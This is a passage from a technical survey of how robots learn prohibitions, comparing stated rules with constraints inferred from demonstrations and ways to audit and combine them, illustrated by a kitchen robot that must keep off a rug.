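People who prefer stated prohibitions often argue that they are easier to check and correct. An owner can read "keep off the rug", see whether it is the rule they meant, and change a word if it isn't. If the robot learned the rule by watching, there may be nothing to read except the numbers in a neural network. This is a good argument, but each step is weaker than it appears. The evidence comes from an experiment on how well people check written rules, simulations of constraint inference, and work on learned rewards. None of these studies compares how quickly people find the same mistake in a stated prohibition and a demonstrated one.

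### Reading a rule and finding what is wrong with it

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice faults in a set of rules they read. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and rules for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. The rules appeared as a logical formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

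Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. They usually recognised rules that worked, but when the rules left a way to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

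Participants had to work out what a whole set of rules still allowed, which was harder than checking a ban on a rug but much like the problem facing an owner with ten household rules. The researchers also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal rules as readable or transparent, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

Reading the list helps even less when the owner has left something out. If the owner never mentioned the cable trailing across the floor, the list has no faulty sentence to find, and the owner has to compare it with the room to notice the omission.

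A robot can also misinterpret a correct sentence without its owner noticing. The owner may approve "keep off the rug" without knowing that the robot's vision system has marked the mat as a rug too. If the system translates the sentence into a map or a short record, the owner can check something closer to the robot's interpretation.

A prohibition written as a sentence is easy to edit, but the edit changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot takes the new sentence as input. HazardWorld's agent received its sentence at the start of each episode, so a correction could take effect in the next one. If a robot learned to obey a rule during training and no longer uses the text, someone has to retrain it before a correction to the text has any effect.

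### Checking a constraint learned from behaviour

An owner can use demonstrations that the learner has not seen to test a constraint it has inferred. If the expert enters a state that the constraint forbids, either the constraint forbids too much or the expert made a mistake. This check cannot detect a constraint that forbids too little, since even one that forbids nothing would pass. A better test is to have the learner predict the expert's choices, because a kitchen robot that had learned no prohibition would be wrong about most of the expert's trips. But this test cannot distinguish a ban on the rug from a ban on the lamp if both lead the robot to predict the same trips to the sink.

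Plots can reveal errors that are hard to see in behaviour, such as the oversized forbidden areas reported in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For simulated walking robots, the researchers plotted the learned cost against a single feature, such as the robot's position along a line, and added a histogram of how often the robot had been at each position. They knew which feature to plot because they had chosen the constraint themselves, whereas an owner would have to guess. With ten features there are 45 possible pairs to plot, and a rule that depends on three features at once may not show up clearly in any of them.

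A plot can also look wrong when the learner has made no mistake. Qadri and colleagues showed that the learned region may be a backward reachable tube, so a forbidden strip of bare floor in front of the rug may just cover the distance a heavy robot needs to stop.

The learner can also ask the expert about cases where two possible rules disagree. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner that keeps a list of every rule, up to a certain length, that fits the answers so far. It takes its current best rule and a rival, constructs a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the expert, who never has to read a formula, whether the sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two rules.

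In one example, a delivery robot must make a delivery after each pickup before picking up anything else. The learner asked about a sequence with two pickups in a row and then a delivery, and the teacher rejected it. With an added hint in words, the learner found the rule after 16 labelled sequences, including the two it started with. Without the hint, it needed 20. The learner identified all 36 target rules when it compared all the rival rules. After an initial ten labelled sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 questions, or 2.5 when an environment limited which sequences were possible. The teacher was a program that always labelled correctly, so the learner would probably need more labels from people, who get tired and make mistakes.

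In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) let the human question the robot in what they call a "driver's test". They prove that a short test can establish that the robot's reward leads to behaviour the human would consider optimal. The test can ask about the reward itself or which of two trajectories the robot prefers. The proof assumes that the robot always acts optimally for its reward, and that robot and human describe the world with the same features. If the robot can only report which action it would take, exact verification is impossible. These results are about rewards, but an owner could similarly ask whether the robot would rather pass a lamp or take a longer route.

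### Why a neural cost function is hard to audit

A neural network computes a cost from thousands of numbers, none of which has to represent "rug" or "lamp". An auditor can check its outputs for particular states, but there are usually far too many states to try them all. Even if the outputs are right for every familiar state, the network may be calculating something other than the intended cost.

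Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear case of this with a reward network. An agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for covering a goal block in one of two corners. The researchers trained the network on the true rewards, which should have been easier than learning from human behaviour. Its outputs closely matched those rewards. But a saliency map, which shows which parts of the input most affect the output, suggested that the network was not using the picture from before the move, which it needed to locate the goal.

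The agent hides the goal block when it covers it, so the researchers suspected that the network was responding only to whether a goal block was visible. To test this, they made pictures that would never occur in the game. The network gave a reward close to 1 when there was no goal block, and close to 0 when there were two, one of which the agent had just reached.

A cost network could make the same kind of mistake by penalizing the robot whenever a lamp is in view. Saliency maps help auditors guess what a network is doing, but they also show differences that don't matter. When Michaud and colleagues put a second goal in the grid, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

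Researchers have tried to make learned rewards easier to inspect. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a reward into a simpler but equivalent one and plot the result. Others have learned rewards as decision trees or logical rules from the start, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that such readable forms can reduce performance.

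### Turning demonstrations into rules people can read

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a method for deriving a written rule from behaviour that complies with it. The method first trains a network to compress and reconstruct the states the experts visited. This network reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a large error suggests that experts rarely visit that state. The method then trains an agent on the task without the constraint. If this agent visits a state that the network reconstructs badly, the state is probably forbidden, since it is rewarding and the experts avoided it. A second network then learns to separate these states from the permitted ones. Its layers correspond to simple comparisons joined by "and" and "or", so the researchers can read a formula from it.

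They tried this on an agent crossing a flat area with one forbidden region. The learned rule was that a point is forbidden if

$$x<10.9\;\wedge\;y>7.6 .$$

The overlap with the true region was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then replaced some of the demonstrations with ones that ignored the constraint.

| Demonstrations that ignored the constraint | Learned rule | Overlap with the true region |
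|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

All four rules are equally easy to read, but the last one leaves much of the forbidden region uncovered. A reader has to know roughly where that region is to notice the gap.

Reading did expose a mistake when the same researchers learned rules from recordings of real drivers on German motorways, in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023). The method draws boxes around the combinations of speed, distance and lane position found in the recordings, and forbids everything outside them. It then trains an agent and drops any rule the agent hardly ever breaks while pursuing reward, on the grounds that such a rule probably isn't a real constraint.

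Most of the surviving rules look sensible, such as keeping at least 18.83 metres from the car in front. But one pushes the agent into the lane to its left when the cars there are far enough away, which Baert and colleagues call debatable. Another forbids driving slower than 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h), which would be a bad rule in a traffic jam. Finding such mistakes takes patience because the full formula has about sixteen parts, several with seven or more conditions.

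A learned formula can also look right but be wrong. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about order and timing from 20 to 100 demonstrations. Its genetic algorithm recombines parts of candidate formulas, favouring those that fit every demonstration and rule out as much of earlier agents' behaviour as possible. One task's true rule was to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order. The learned formula mentioned the same three regions, with distances within 0.001 of the true ones, but combined them differently. Of the trajectories that satisfied it, 18.5% broke the true rule. In a wiping task, the learned formula also differed in structure from the true one, but none of the trajectories that satisfied it broke the true rule. Testing the formulas on trajectories therefore revealed more than comparing them by eye would have.

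*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write reward functions as Python code from expert trajectories. It recovers rewards rather than prohibitions, but the resulting code can be easy to read. The model first writes several functions based on a few expert trajectories. These should give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to states from random behaviour. The system then repeatedly picks one of the better functions and prompts the model to correct it, using some of the states it scored wrongly. In some tasks, the system also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour as new examples of what should score low.

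On 20 simulated tasks such as opening a door or picking up a ball, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the code to score the expert's states above all the others, including in held-out recordings. An agent trained on a single reward function for all the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. An imitation method using 2,000 trajectories per task succeeded 31% of the time. Some of the code was still wrong, and in a task where the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often ignored the order. The researchers say such errors are easy to fix by adding an example of the wrong behaviour, but someone has to notice the error first.

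Neat code can still mislead its readers. In code for a simulated hopping robot, GRACE commented that one line was a bonus for negative values of "feature 0", but the line lowers the reward when feature 0 is negative. Someone who read only the comments would get this backwards. Checking the arithmetic would reveal the error, but the reader would still need the simulator's manual to find out what feature 0 measures.

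GRACE would also need changes before it could learn a ban on the rug. In the door and ball tasks, the researchers counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as correct. Doing the same here would be enough to learn that the robot should reach the sink, but it would leave out the detour around the rug, which is the only evidence of the ban.

### Correcting a robot while it works

A robot can also check its plans against a list of written rules and add to the list when it finds a gap. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Its Constraint Space stores safety rules as plain sentences. For each task, a small model selects the rules that apply to the scene, and GPT-5.5 uses them to plan the robot's movements. A second model, the Safety Inspector, then examines the plan. If the inspector rejects the plan,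 it sends a corrected list of rules back to the planner. After three rejections, the robot asks a human for help.

When the inspector finds a rule that the store lacks, GPT-5.5 reviews the correction. If it approves, the system adds the rule and trains both the selector and the inspector on the case. GPT-5.5 is also the planner, so it may miss the same hazards in both roles. However, each added rule is a sentence that the owner can read and delete.

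The selector was the weak point in the tests. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from, it found 37.5% of the rules that applied, and about 40% of the rules it selected were relevant. Picking the same number of rules by similarity of wording found 24.3% of those that applied. An owner could therefore find the right rule in the store and not know that the robot had left it out of the plan.

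The inspector did much better. With each of three underlying models, it correctly accepted or rejected between 90% and 97.7% of 390 test cases, and it recovered about 98% of the relevant rules missing from its input. It was less successful at fixing bad plans. When it rightly rejected one, its complete correction matched the expected one in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases.

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole system on 50 scenes in five batches of ten, letting it learn after each batch. The number of final plans per batch that passed inspection and that people judged safe and complete was three, four, two, two and five. The last batch had the best result, but this is weak evidence that the corrections accumulate, because there were so few scenes and the batches differed in difficulty. On a real robot, the system moved a pair of scissors out of the way before reaching for a roll of tape. It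 does not yet handle rules about order or timing.

### Auditing a robot that avoids the lamp

Suppose the kitchen robot watched the expert take the detour and inferred that it must avoid the lamp, when the owner meant the rug. The owner could check for this mistake in several ways.

| Check | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the robot go to the sink | It takes the detour, as it should | Almost nothing, but the mistake stays hidden |
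| Record more of the expert's trips to the sink | The expert never breaks the learned rule | One trip each, and the mistake stays hidden |
| Record the expert fetching a book from beyond the lamp | The expert breaks the learned rule | One trip |
| Read the learned rule | It mentions the lamp | A few seconds, if the rule is in readable form |
| Answer the robot's question about passing a lamp with no rug nearby | "Yes" rules out the lamp | One answer |
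| Roll up the rug and watch | The robot still takes the detour | One trip with a travel cost of 6 instead of 4 |
| Take away the lamp and watch | The robot drives over the rug | A dirty rug, unless the test is in a simulator |

Rolling up the rug is a safe test, but it shows only that the robot avoids something besides the rug, perhaps the lamp or that part of the floor. Taking away the lamp shows the more serious part of the mistake, that the robot will drive over rugs, but in a real kitchen the owner has to let it drive over the rug to find this out.

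A single question can be enough because the robot already knows that something on the short route is off limits. If the only candidates are the rug, the lamp or both, a "yes" to passing the lamp leaves just the rug. If there were eight objects on the route and exactly one was forbidden, three questions would be enough, as long as the robot could ask each time about a route past any four of the objects. If any combination might be forbidden, the robot could need as many as eight questions.

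If the robot uses a written rule, the owner can correct the mistake by changing one word, but should then check that the robot can recognise a rug. With a neural cost function, the owner would have to record errands that pass the lamp and retrain the network. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one training run took two to four hours for the simulated robots and 10 to 12 hours for the driving tasks. After retraining, the owner would have to repeat the checks, because the new network might penalise something else near the rug.

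All of this assumes that the owner has some reason to suspect the lamp, but the robot's behavior in the original kitchen doesn't provide one. The likelihood calculation does provide one, because it gives the rug and the lamp exactly the same score. If the robot reported this tie instead of picking the rug or the lamp, its owner would know which question to answer.

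## Combining demonstrations with language

A robot that has only watched the expert take the detour rates the rug and the lamp as equally likely to be off limits. One remark from the owner can settle which it is, and the remark can be quite vague because the demonstration has already narrowed the options to things on the short route. Several groups have built learners that combine language with demonstrations. Much of their evidence comes from work on learning rewards. The rest comes from work, mostly in simulation, on learning constraints or the rules of a whole task.

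### Multiplying the evidence

Let c be a candidate constraint, D the demonstrations and u an utterance, meaning something the owner has said. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid D,u)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(D\mid c)\,P(u\mid c).$$

P(c) is how plausible the constraint was beforehand. P(D | c) is the probability of the expert's behaviour under that constraint, which is the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry's method calculates. P(u | c) is the probability that an owner with that constraint in mind would choose those words. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the same rule for learning a reward from any mixture of demonstrations, sentences, corrections and other feedback.

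Suppose the robot starts with three equally plausible candidates: a ban on the rug, the lamp or the mat. It watches the expert take the detour, which crosses the mat. The owner then says "Keep off the soft flooring". An owner who meant the rug or the mat might well use this phrase, so each gets a likelihood of 0.45. An owner who meant the lamp would rarely put it that way, so the lamp gets 0.10. (These likelihoods are made up for the example.)

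| Candidate | Demonstrations alone | Sentence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Lamp | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mat | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The demonstrations rule out the mat but leave the rug and the lamp equally likely. The sentence makes the lamp unlikely but leaves the rug and the mat equally likely. Combining the two gives the rug a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, although neither source alone raised it above 0.50.

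A real robot would need a way to estimate P(u | c). Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence as a choice from the sentences the person could have used. Each sentence is worth the average reward of the trajectories that comply with it, and the person is more likely to choose a sentence that is worth more. This prevents some implausible readings. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. By the same reasoning, an owner who meant only the rug could have said "rug", so "soft flooring" suggests that the ban includes the mat. The expert's trips across the mat rule that out, so the robot can attribute the phrase to loose wording.

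The multiplication assumes that D and u are independent given c, meaning that once the constraint is fixed, what the owner says does not depend on what the expert did. This is reasonable if the owner wrote the rule down last week, but not if the owner walks around the rug and then says "not that way", because those words can't be understood without the walk. The last factor should then be P(u | D, c). A related mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the owner repeats the remark about soft flooring and the robot treats it as new evidence, the probability of the rug constraint rises from 0.82 to 0.95, although the owner has told it nothing new.

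Jeon and colleagues also let the robot request whichever type of feedback it calculated would teach it most. In their tests, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and asking people to compare two trajectories was best later. Those tests did not include sentences, but in the kitchen a sentence would likewise be more useful once a few trips had narrowed the choice to the rug and the lamp.

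### Flight bookings

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to learn from both words and choices, studied flight requests rather than robots. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may be choosing the most expensive of three flights. A learner that considers only the chosen flight might infer that this person likes expensive tickets. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more, just as naming the rug would rule out the lamp.

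The model assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general:

$$P(u\mid\theta)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid\theta).$$

Here θ is the person's preferences, and α, which the researchers set to 0.5, is the weight on getting the right flight now. P_action is high for words that would lead a listener to the best available flight. P_reward is high for words that describe the preferences.

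To test the model, the researchers paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One worker received made-up preferences about eight features, such as price and airline, and conveyed them to the other over six rounds, each with three new flights. The 2,568 messages ranged from "i like the flight that is \$64", whose wording doesn't help with later flights, to "anything but american", which is a prohibition. The model then had to choose among three unseen flights. It chose correctly 59.1% of the time when it used both the descriptions in the messages and the flights they pointed to, 57.8% with only the descriptions, and 52.8% with only the flights. Guessing would give 33%.

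The wording helped most in the early rounds. People tended to repeat their strongest preferences, so later messages added less, while each new flight gave some information about all eight features. However, the users never demonstrated anything, so the model had to infer from each message which flight the user meant, and the part that did this was right only 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest also letting users click on the flight, which would supply a real demonstration.

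### Marking the features that matter

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to specify which parts of a demonstration a learner should attend to. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning.) In the main example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, near a laptop and a person. If a teacher guides the arm in a curve, the robot can't determine whether the teacher wanted it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person or move in curves.

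The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, such as the position of the laptop and the angle of the mug. When the teacher says "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The resulting list is the mask, m. The learner then adds a masking loss to its training:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s\in\xi}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid u)-r_\theta(s\mid u)\,\big|\Big].$$

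Here r_θ is the learned reward, which depends on the sentence u as well as the state s. The state s^(j) is the same as s except for random noise added to its jth number. If the mask marks that number as irrelevant, any change in the reward counts as an error. If it marks the number as relevant, the term is zero and the reward may depend on it freely. Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IRL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{mask}},$$

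where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, and λ sets how much the mask counts. In the kitchen, a mask that marked the lamp as irrelevant would push the learner to explain the detour by the rug.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a mistaken mask would then remove information that the learner needs, and no amount of data could restore it. Hwang and colleagues compared deletion with the masking loss in simulation, scoring each learner by how often its reward favoured the better of two trajectories. With correct masks, both approaches did better than a learner that received the sentence but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the masking loss still helped. The learner without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match the one trained with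 the masking loss.

People often leave out part of an instruction. "Stay away" could refer to the table, the laptop or the person. To fill the gap, the researchers give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask what command would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstration bends away from the table and the shortest path does not, the command was probably "Stay away from the table". Constraint inference uses the same reasoning, but compares the demonstration with all the better options the expert passed up instead of a single shortest path. The demonstration helps determine what the instruction means, so here too the two are not independent.

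GPT-5 recovered the right command 76.4% of the time, averaged over six preferences and five rounds of queries. Some of the sentences it was given left out the object, as in "Stay close", and others contained only the object, as in "Table". An answer counted as correct if the right command was among GPT-5's suggestions, but it usually made only one. The researchers then trained the reward on the best of the five rounds, so the training results are a little better than a user could expect.

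The masks were less reliable than the commands.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that really mattered | Numbers that mattered and were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

If the mask includes something irrelevant, such as the lamp, the learner may still take it as a reason for the demonstrated behavior. If the mask leaves out something that matters, training makes the reward less sensitive to it, and the robot may carry coffee over the laptop. Clarifying the instruction made the mask less likely to include irrelevant things but slightly more likely to omit relevant ones, which is a bad tradeoff for a prohibition.

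For a test on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding the arm by hand. Each learned reward was then used to pick the best of a set of test trajectories. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the true best was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with no mask, and 59.4% smaller with correct masks. Mistakes in GPT-4o's masks therefore reduced the improvement by about a quarter.

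Masked IRL learns rewards rather than constraints, so the robot avoids the laptop only because the reward is lower near it. The method helps a learner identify what a prohibition is about, but a separate mechanism is needed to make the prohibition binding.

### Filling a gap in the instructions

A teacher may also forget to mention a rule. In an example from *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024), a robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The user tells the robot to avoid lava and eventually reach a charger, but forgets to add that a wet robot must dry off before charging. Two demonstrations make up for the omission. In one, the wind blows the expert off course into water, and the expert visits a drying tile before going to the charger.

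The method learns an automaton, a small machine like the one that tracked visits to lava and water in HazardWorld's rules. It reads the sequence of tiles the robot has visited and accepts or rejects it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the smallest automata that agree with every sequence labelled so far.
2. It picks a sequence on which two of them disagree and asks a language model whether the rules allow it. The model has the user's instructions and may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A "yes" or "no" becomes a new label, and the algorithm repeats this until it has used up its allowance of questions.
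3. It calculates how an expert who followed the resulting automaton would behave. If the real demonstrations would then be surprising, it guesses which labels would make them less so.
4. It adds these guesses to the labels and starts again.

Suppose the current automaton requires only that the robot reach a charger. An expert following it would cut through the lava, but the real expert went around, so the algorithm guesses that sequences with lava are forbidden. In the same way, an expert with no rule about drying would go from the water straight to the charger. The algorithm finally returns the automaton A with the lowest score

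$$U(A,D)=-\log P(D\mid A)+\lambda\,\text{size}(A),$$

which favours automata that are small and make the demonstrations likely.

When the algorithm could not ask the language model questions, it never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the time allowed. With up to 32 questions per round, many runs found the true automaton, and others found one nearly indistinguishable from it on that grid. The instructions alone were also not enough, since even when they included the rule about drying off, the algorithm needed 5 to 15 rounds of comparison with the demonstrations to find a good automaton. Leaving the rule out of the instructions made little difference to the version described above, because the demonstrations supplied it.

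Letting the language model answer "unsure" helped a good deal. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered anyway, so the automaton ended up with rules that nobody had given. In one such exchange, the model kept answering after checking only one of the three rules. It did even worse when asked to write the whole automaton, and the result looked almost random. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is weak by present standards, so newer models might manage this. The experiment also covers only one task on one grid.

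### Dividing the work

The learners described so far use words and demonstrations as evidence about the same thing, but the two can also teach different things. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations how to position two parts so that they join. If it then makes a join that is physically possible but not allowed, the teacher states the constraint it has broken.

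*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee et al., 2025) uses language to select the task and demonstrations to learn the constraints. A user might ask a robot arm to build a pyramid from cubes. A language model breaks this into steps such as "0.05 meters right of object one". A second model turns each step into a vector, and a small network converts the vector into the weights of a function that measures how far the arm is from doing what the step requires. The network learned this conversion from 20 demonstrations of each of 90 steps.

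The system learns the constraints much as Chou and colleagues' algorithm does, from simulated movements that would have done the task more cheaply than the expert did. It looks for parameters ρ of a boundary function g such that

$$g(x,\rho)\le 0\ \text{ at every step of every demonstration,}$$
$$g(x,\rho)>0\ \text{ at one or more steps of every cheaper movement.}$$

The researchers first use separate demonstrations, in which the forbidden region makes no difference, to learn what the expert was trying to minimise. The kitchen's owner could similarly have the expert walk around a room where nothing is off limits. If the expert took detours there too, the robot could avoid treating such detours as signs of a prohibition. The researchers admit that recording two sets of demonstrations is cumbersome.

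They compared their system with NARRATE, in which a language model, guided by examples from engineers, writes both the task and the constraints as formulas. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 50 simulated runs.

| Task | Success, DEMONSTRATE | Success, NARRATE | Collisions, DEMONSTRATE | Collisions, NARRATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 88 | 92 | 0 | 2 |
| Make an L from cubes | 60 | 58 | 8 | 12 |
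| Build a pyramid | 80 | 76 | 10 | 22 |
| Wipe a pan | 94 | 62 | 4 | 4 |

Collisions ended 5.5% of runs with the constraints learned from demonstrations and 10% with the written ones. This is one of the few comparisons of the two kinds of constraints on the same tasks, but it is imperfect because the two systems also represent the task differently, and a control program rather than a person provided the demonstrations.

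The system will not carry out steps that differ too much from those in its demonstrations. After demonstrations of movements between 4 and 12 centimetres, it opened a drawer 5.8 centimetres when asked for 5 and 8.9 when asked for 10, but did not attempt 15. The constraints do not vary with the task or the command, so a user can't add a new one by talking to the robot and would have to record more demonstrations, for example after buying a rug.

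Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Their robot learns the task from demonstrations, and the user states the prohibition in temporal logic. They point out that a stated safety rule replaces a potentially infinite set of negative demonstrations. With five kinds of tile, for example, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten tiles, and about 8.7 million of them include lava. The formula G ¬lava rules out all of these, along with every longer sequence that includes lava.

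The learner first arranges the demonstrations as a tree that branches wherever two of them differ. It then merges similar points in the tree to get a small automaton that also covers sequences not in the demonstrations, and uses the frequency of each choice to estimate what the expert prefers. A setting controls how readily it merges points. The researchers tried this with five demonstrations of a task much like the one with the forgotten rule about drying off. The automaton included the rule when merging was cautious but lost it when merging was aggressive. It then accepted any route to a charger.

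A stated rule prevents this. One way to apply it is to delete everything in the automaton that breaks the rule after learning, but the deletions distort the estimates of the expert's preferences. Watanabe and colleagues therefore apply the rule during learning. They build a second automaton from the formula and label each point in the tree with the setting this automaton would be in, such as "wet" or "dry". The learner may merge two points only if their labels match, so it cannot treat a wet robot as a dry one and learn that a wet robot may charge. In the test with aggressive merging, both approaches obeyed the rule, but the average error in the estimated preferences was about 22 times smaller when the rule applied during learning.

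A stated prohibition can't correct every error in what the robot learns from demonstrations. With cautious merging, the robot also learned that it had to go straight from the drying carpet to the charger, because every demonstration that used the carpet happened to do so. A safety formula can only forbid things, so it could not remove this requirement and let the robot wander first, but more varied demonstrations could.

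"Reactive" in the title refers to planning in a world where other agents move. The planner treats the task as a game against those agents and looks for a strategy that works against every possible response. A robot arm learned to make a cocktail from three examples and a rule about which bottle had to come last. It followed the rule even when a person borrowed bottles while it was working.

The user has to write the rule in logic, so a household version would also need to translate the owner's sentence.

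### When words and behaviour disagree

The robot can resolve some disagreements between the words and the demonstrations by interpreting the words more narrowly, as it did with "soft flooring". Others remain under every reasonable interpretation, as when the owner bans the rug and then walks across it every morning.

Joint inference handles this second case badly. If the constraints are hard, one trip across the rug rules out the ban, however firmly the owner stated it. The short route also passes the lamp, so if the expert has used both that route and the detour, all three candidates from the worked example have zero likelihood and the formula gives no answer.

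Allowing for lapses avoids the zeros, but repeated crossings can then outweigh the owner's sentence too quickly. Suppose the sentence is 1,000 times as likely if there is a ban as if there isn't, while each crossing is 50 times as likely if there isn't one. Starting from even odds, the robot that has heard the sentence is 95% sure of the ban after one crossing, 29% sure after two and less than 1% sure after three. The calculation counts each crossing as separate evidence, but the three probably have a single explanation, perhaps that the owner thinks the rule is only for robots.

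Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what an agent should do when two sources of information about a reward conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may talk about toast to impress her friends, or she may mean it and give in to cake in weak moments. A learner that relies on her words and one that relies on her behaviour will reach confident but conflicting conclusions, so one of them has made a wrong assumption. Whatever her true reward is, one source makes it look very unlikely, so multiplying the two likelihoods gives a result that means little. They argue that the agent should instead become less certain, keep its options open and find out more.

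Their method, called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with one reward learned from each source. It simulates an agent pursuing each reward, mixes the two sets of trajectories in a random proportion, and infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a spread of rewards. Let F(θ) be the average amount of each thing, such as toast or cake, that an agent pursuing reward θ produces. Every reward θ in the spread then satisfies

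$$F(\theta)=\alpha F(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)F(\theta_2),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the original rewards. An agent that follows any of these rewards therefore does no worse, by Alice's true reward, than if it had followed the worse of the original two.

To keep its options open, the agent also avoids actions that would make any of the likely rewards harder to pursue. For an action a in state s, this harm is

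$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big],$$

where Q_r(s, a) is the total reward r the agent can still earn after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. In a small simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast. The right behaviour was to make dough, which both need, and then stop. MIRD was among the best methods at keeping either reward from overwhelming the other, though it sometimes did nothing at all. It was too confident when both sources were wrong. It used up the flour on dough even when Alice might have wanted pasta, because neither original reward would have led to pasta. A variant that mixes the two rewards feature by feature saved the flour, but at the price of knowing less about what to do. The tests used a very small world with simple rewards, and the agent never actually asked Alice anything.

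The same approach gives a sensible result for the rug. The detour adds 2 units of travel and rules out no later options, whereas a stain may be permanent. If crossing a forbidden rug is as bad as 20 units of travel, the robot should use the short route only if it thinks the chance of a ban is below 10%. After three mornings, the robot that multiplied likelihoods would cross. A robot that had become less certain would keep to the detour until it could ask. The approach favours the stated prohibition here only because obeying it does little harm. If the owner has said to keep the back door shut and then opens it during a fire, obeying those words may be the choice that can't be undone.

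The owner's decision to speak also provides some evidence. Jeon and colleagues argue that when people can give several kinds of feedback, which kind they choose is informative too. An owner who crosses the rug every day could have let the robot copy this, so forbidding it instead suggests that the rule is meant for the robot.

None of the combined methods was built mainly to settle such disagreements, but each has a way to do so, usually because of a detail of its design.

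| Method | What the words contribute | What happens if behaviour contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A choice and a description | The model gives both readings equal weight |
| Hwang and colleagues | The features that matter | The demonstrations decide how those features matter |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Answers about particular sequences | The demonstrations mostly prevail |
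| Rickenbach and colleagues | The task | The learned constraints stay in force |
| Watanabe and colleagues | The constraint | The stated rule prevails |

In Masked IRL, the mask shows that the laptop matters but not whether the robot should approach it or avoid it. If every demonstration labelled "Stay away from the laptop" went close to it, the learner would fit a reward for going close. The method that asks a language model about sequences does so only when a sequence has no stored label. Some stored labels are guesses from the demonstrations, and the model never gets to correct them. The final score measures only the automaton's size and its fit to the demonstrations, so agreeing with the user's instructions doesn't improve an automaton's score.

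Watanabe and colleagues give the stated rule priority, but their proof that learning preserves the rule assumes that no demonstration breaks it. If one does, the user can discard that demonstration before learning or delete the forbidden behaviour afterwards. Either way, the robot ignores the contradiction, which is right if the expert made a mistake but wrong if the rule is too broad. For systems such as self-driving cars, Jeon and colleagues accept that designers may need to set some constraints in advance and not let users' feedback change them.

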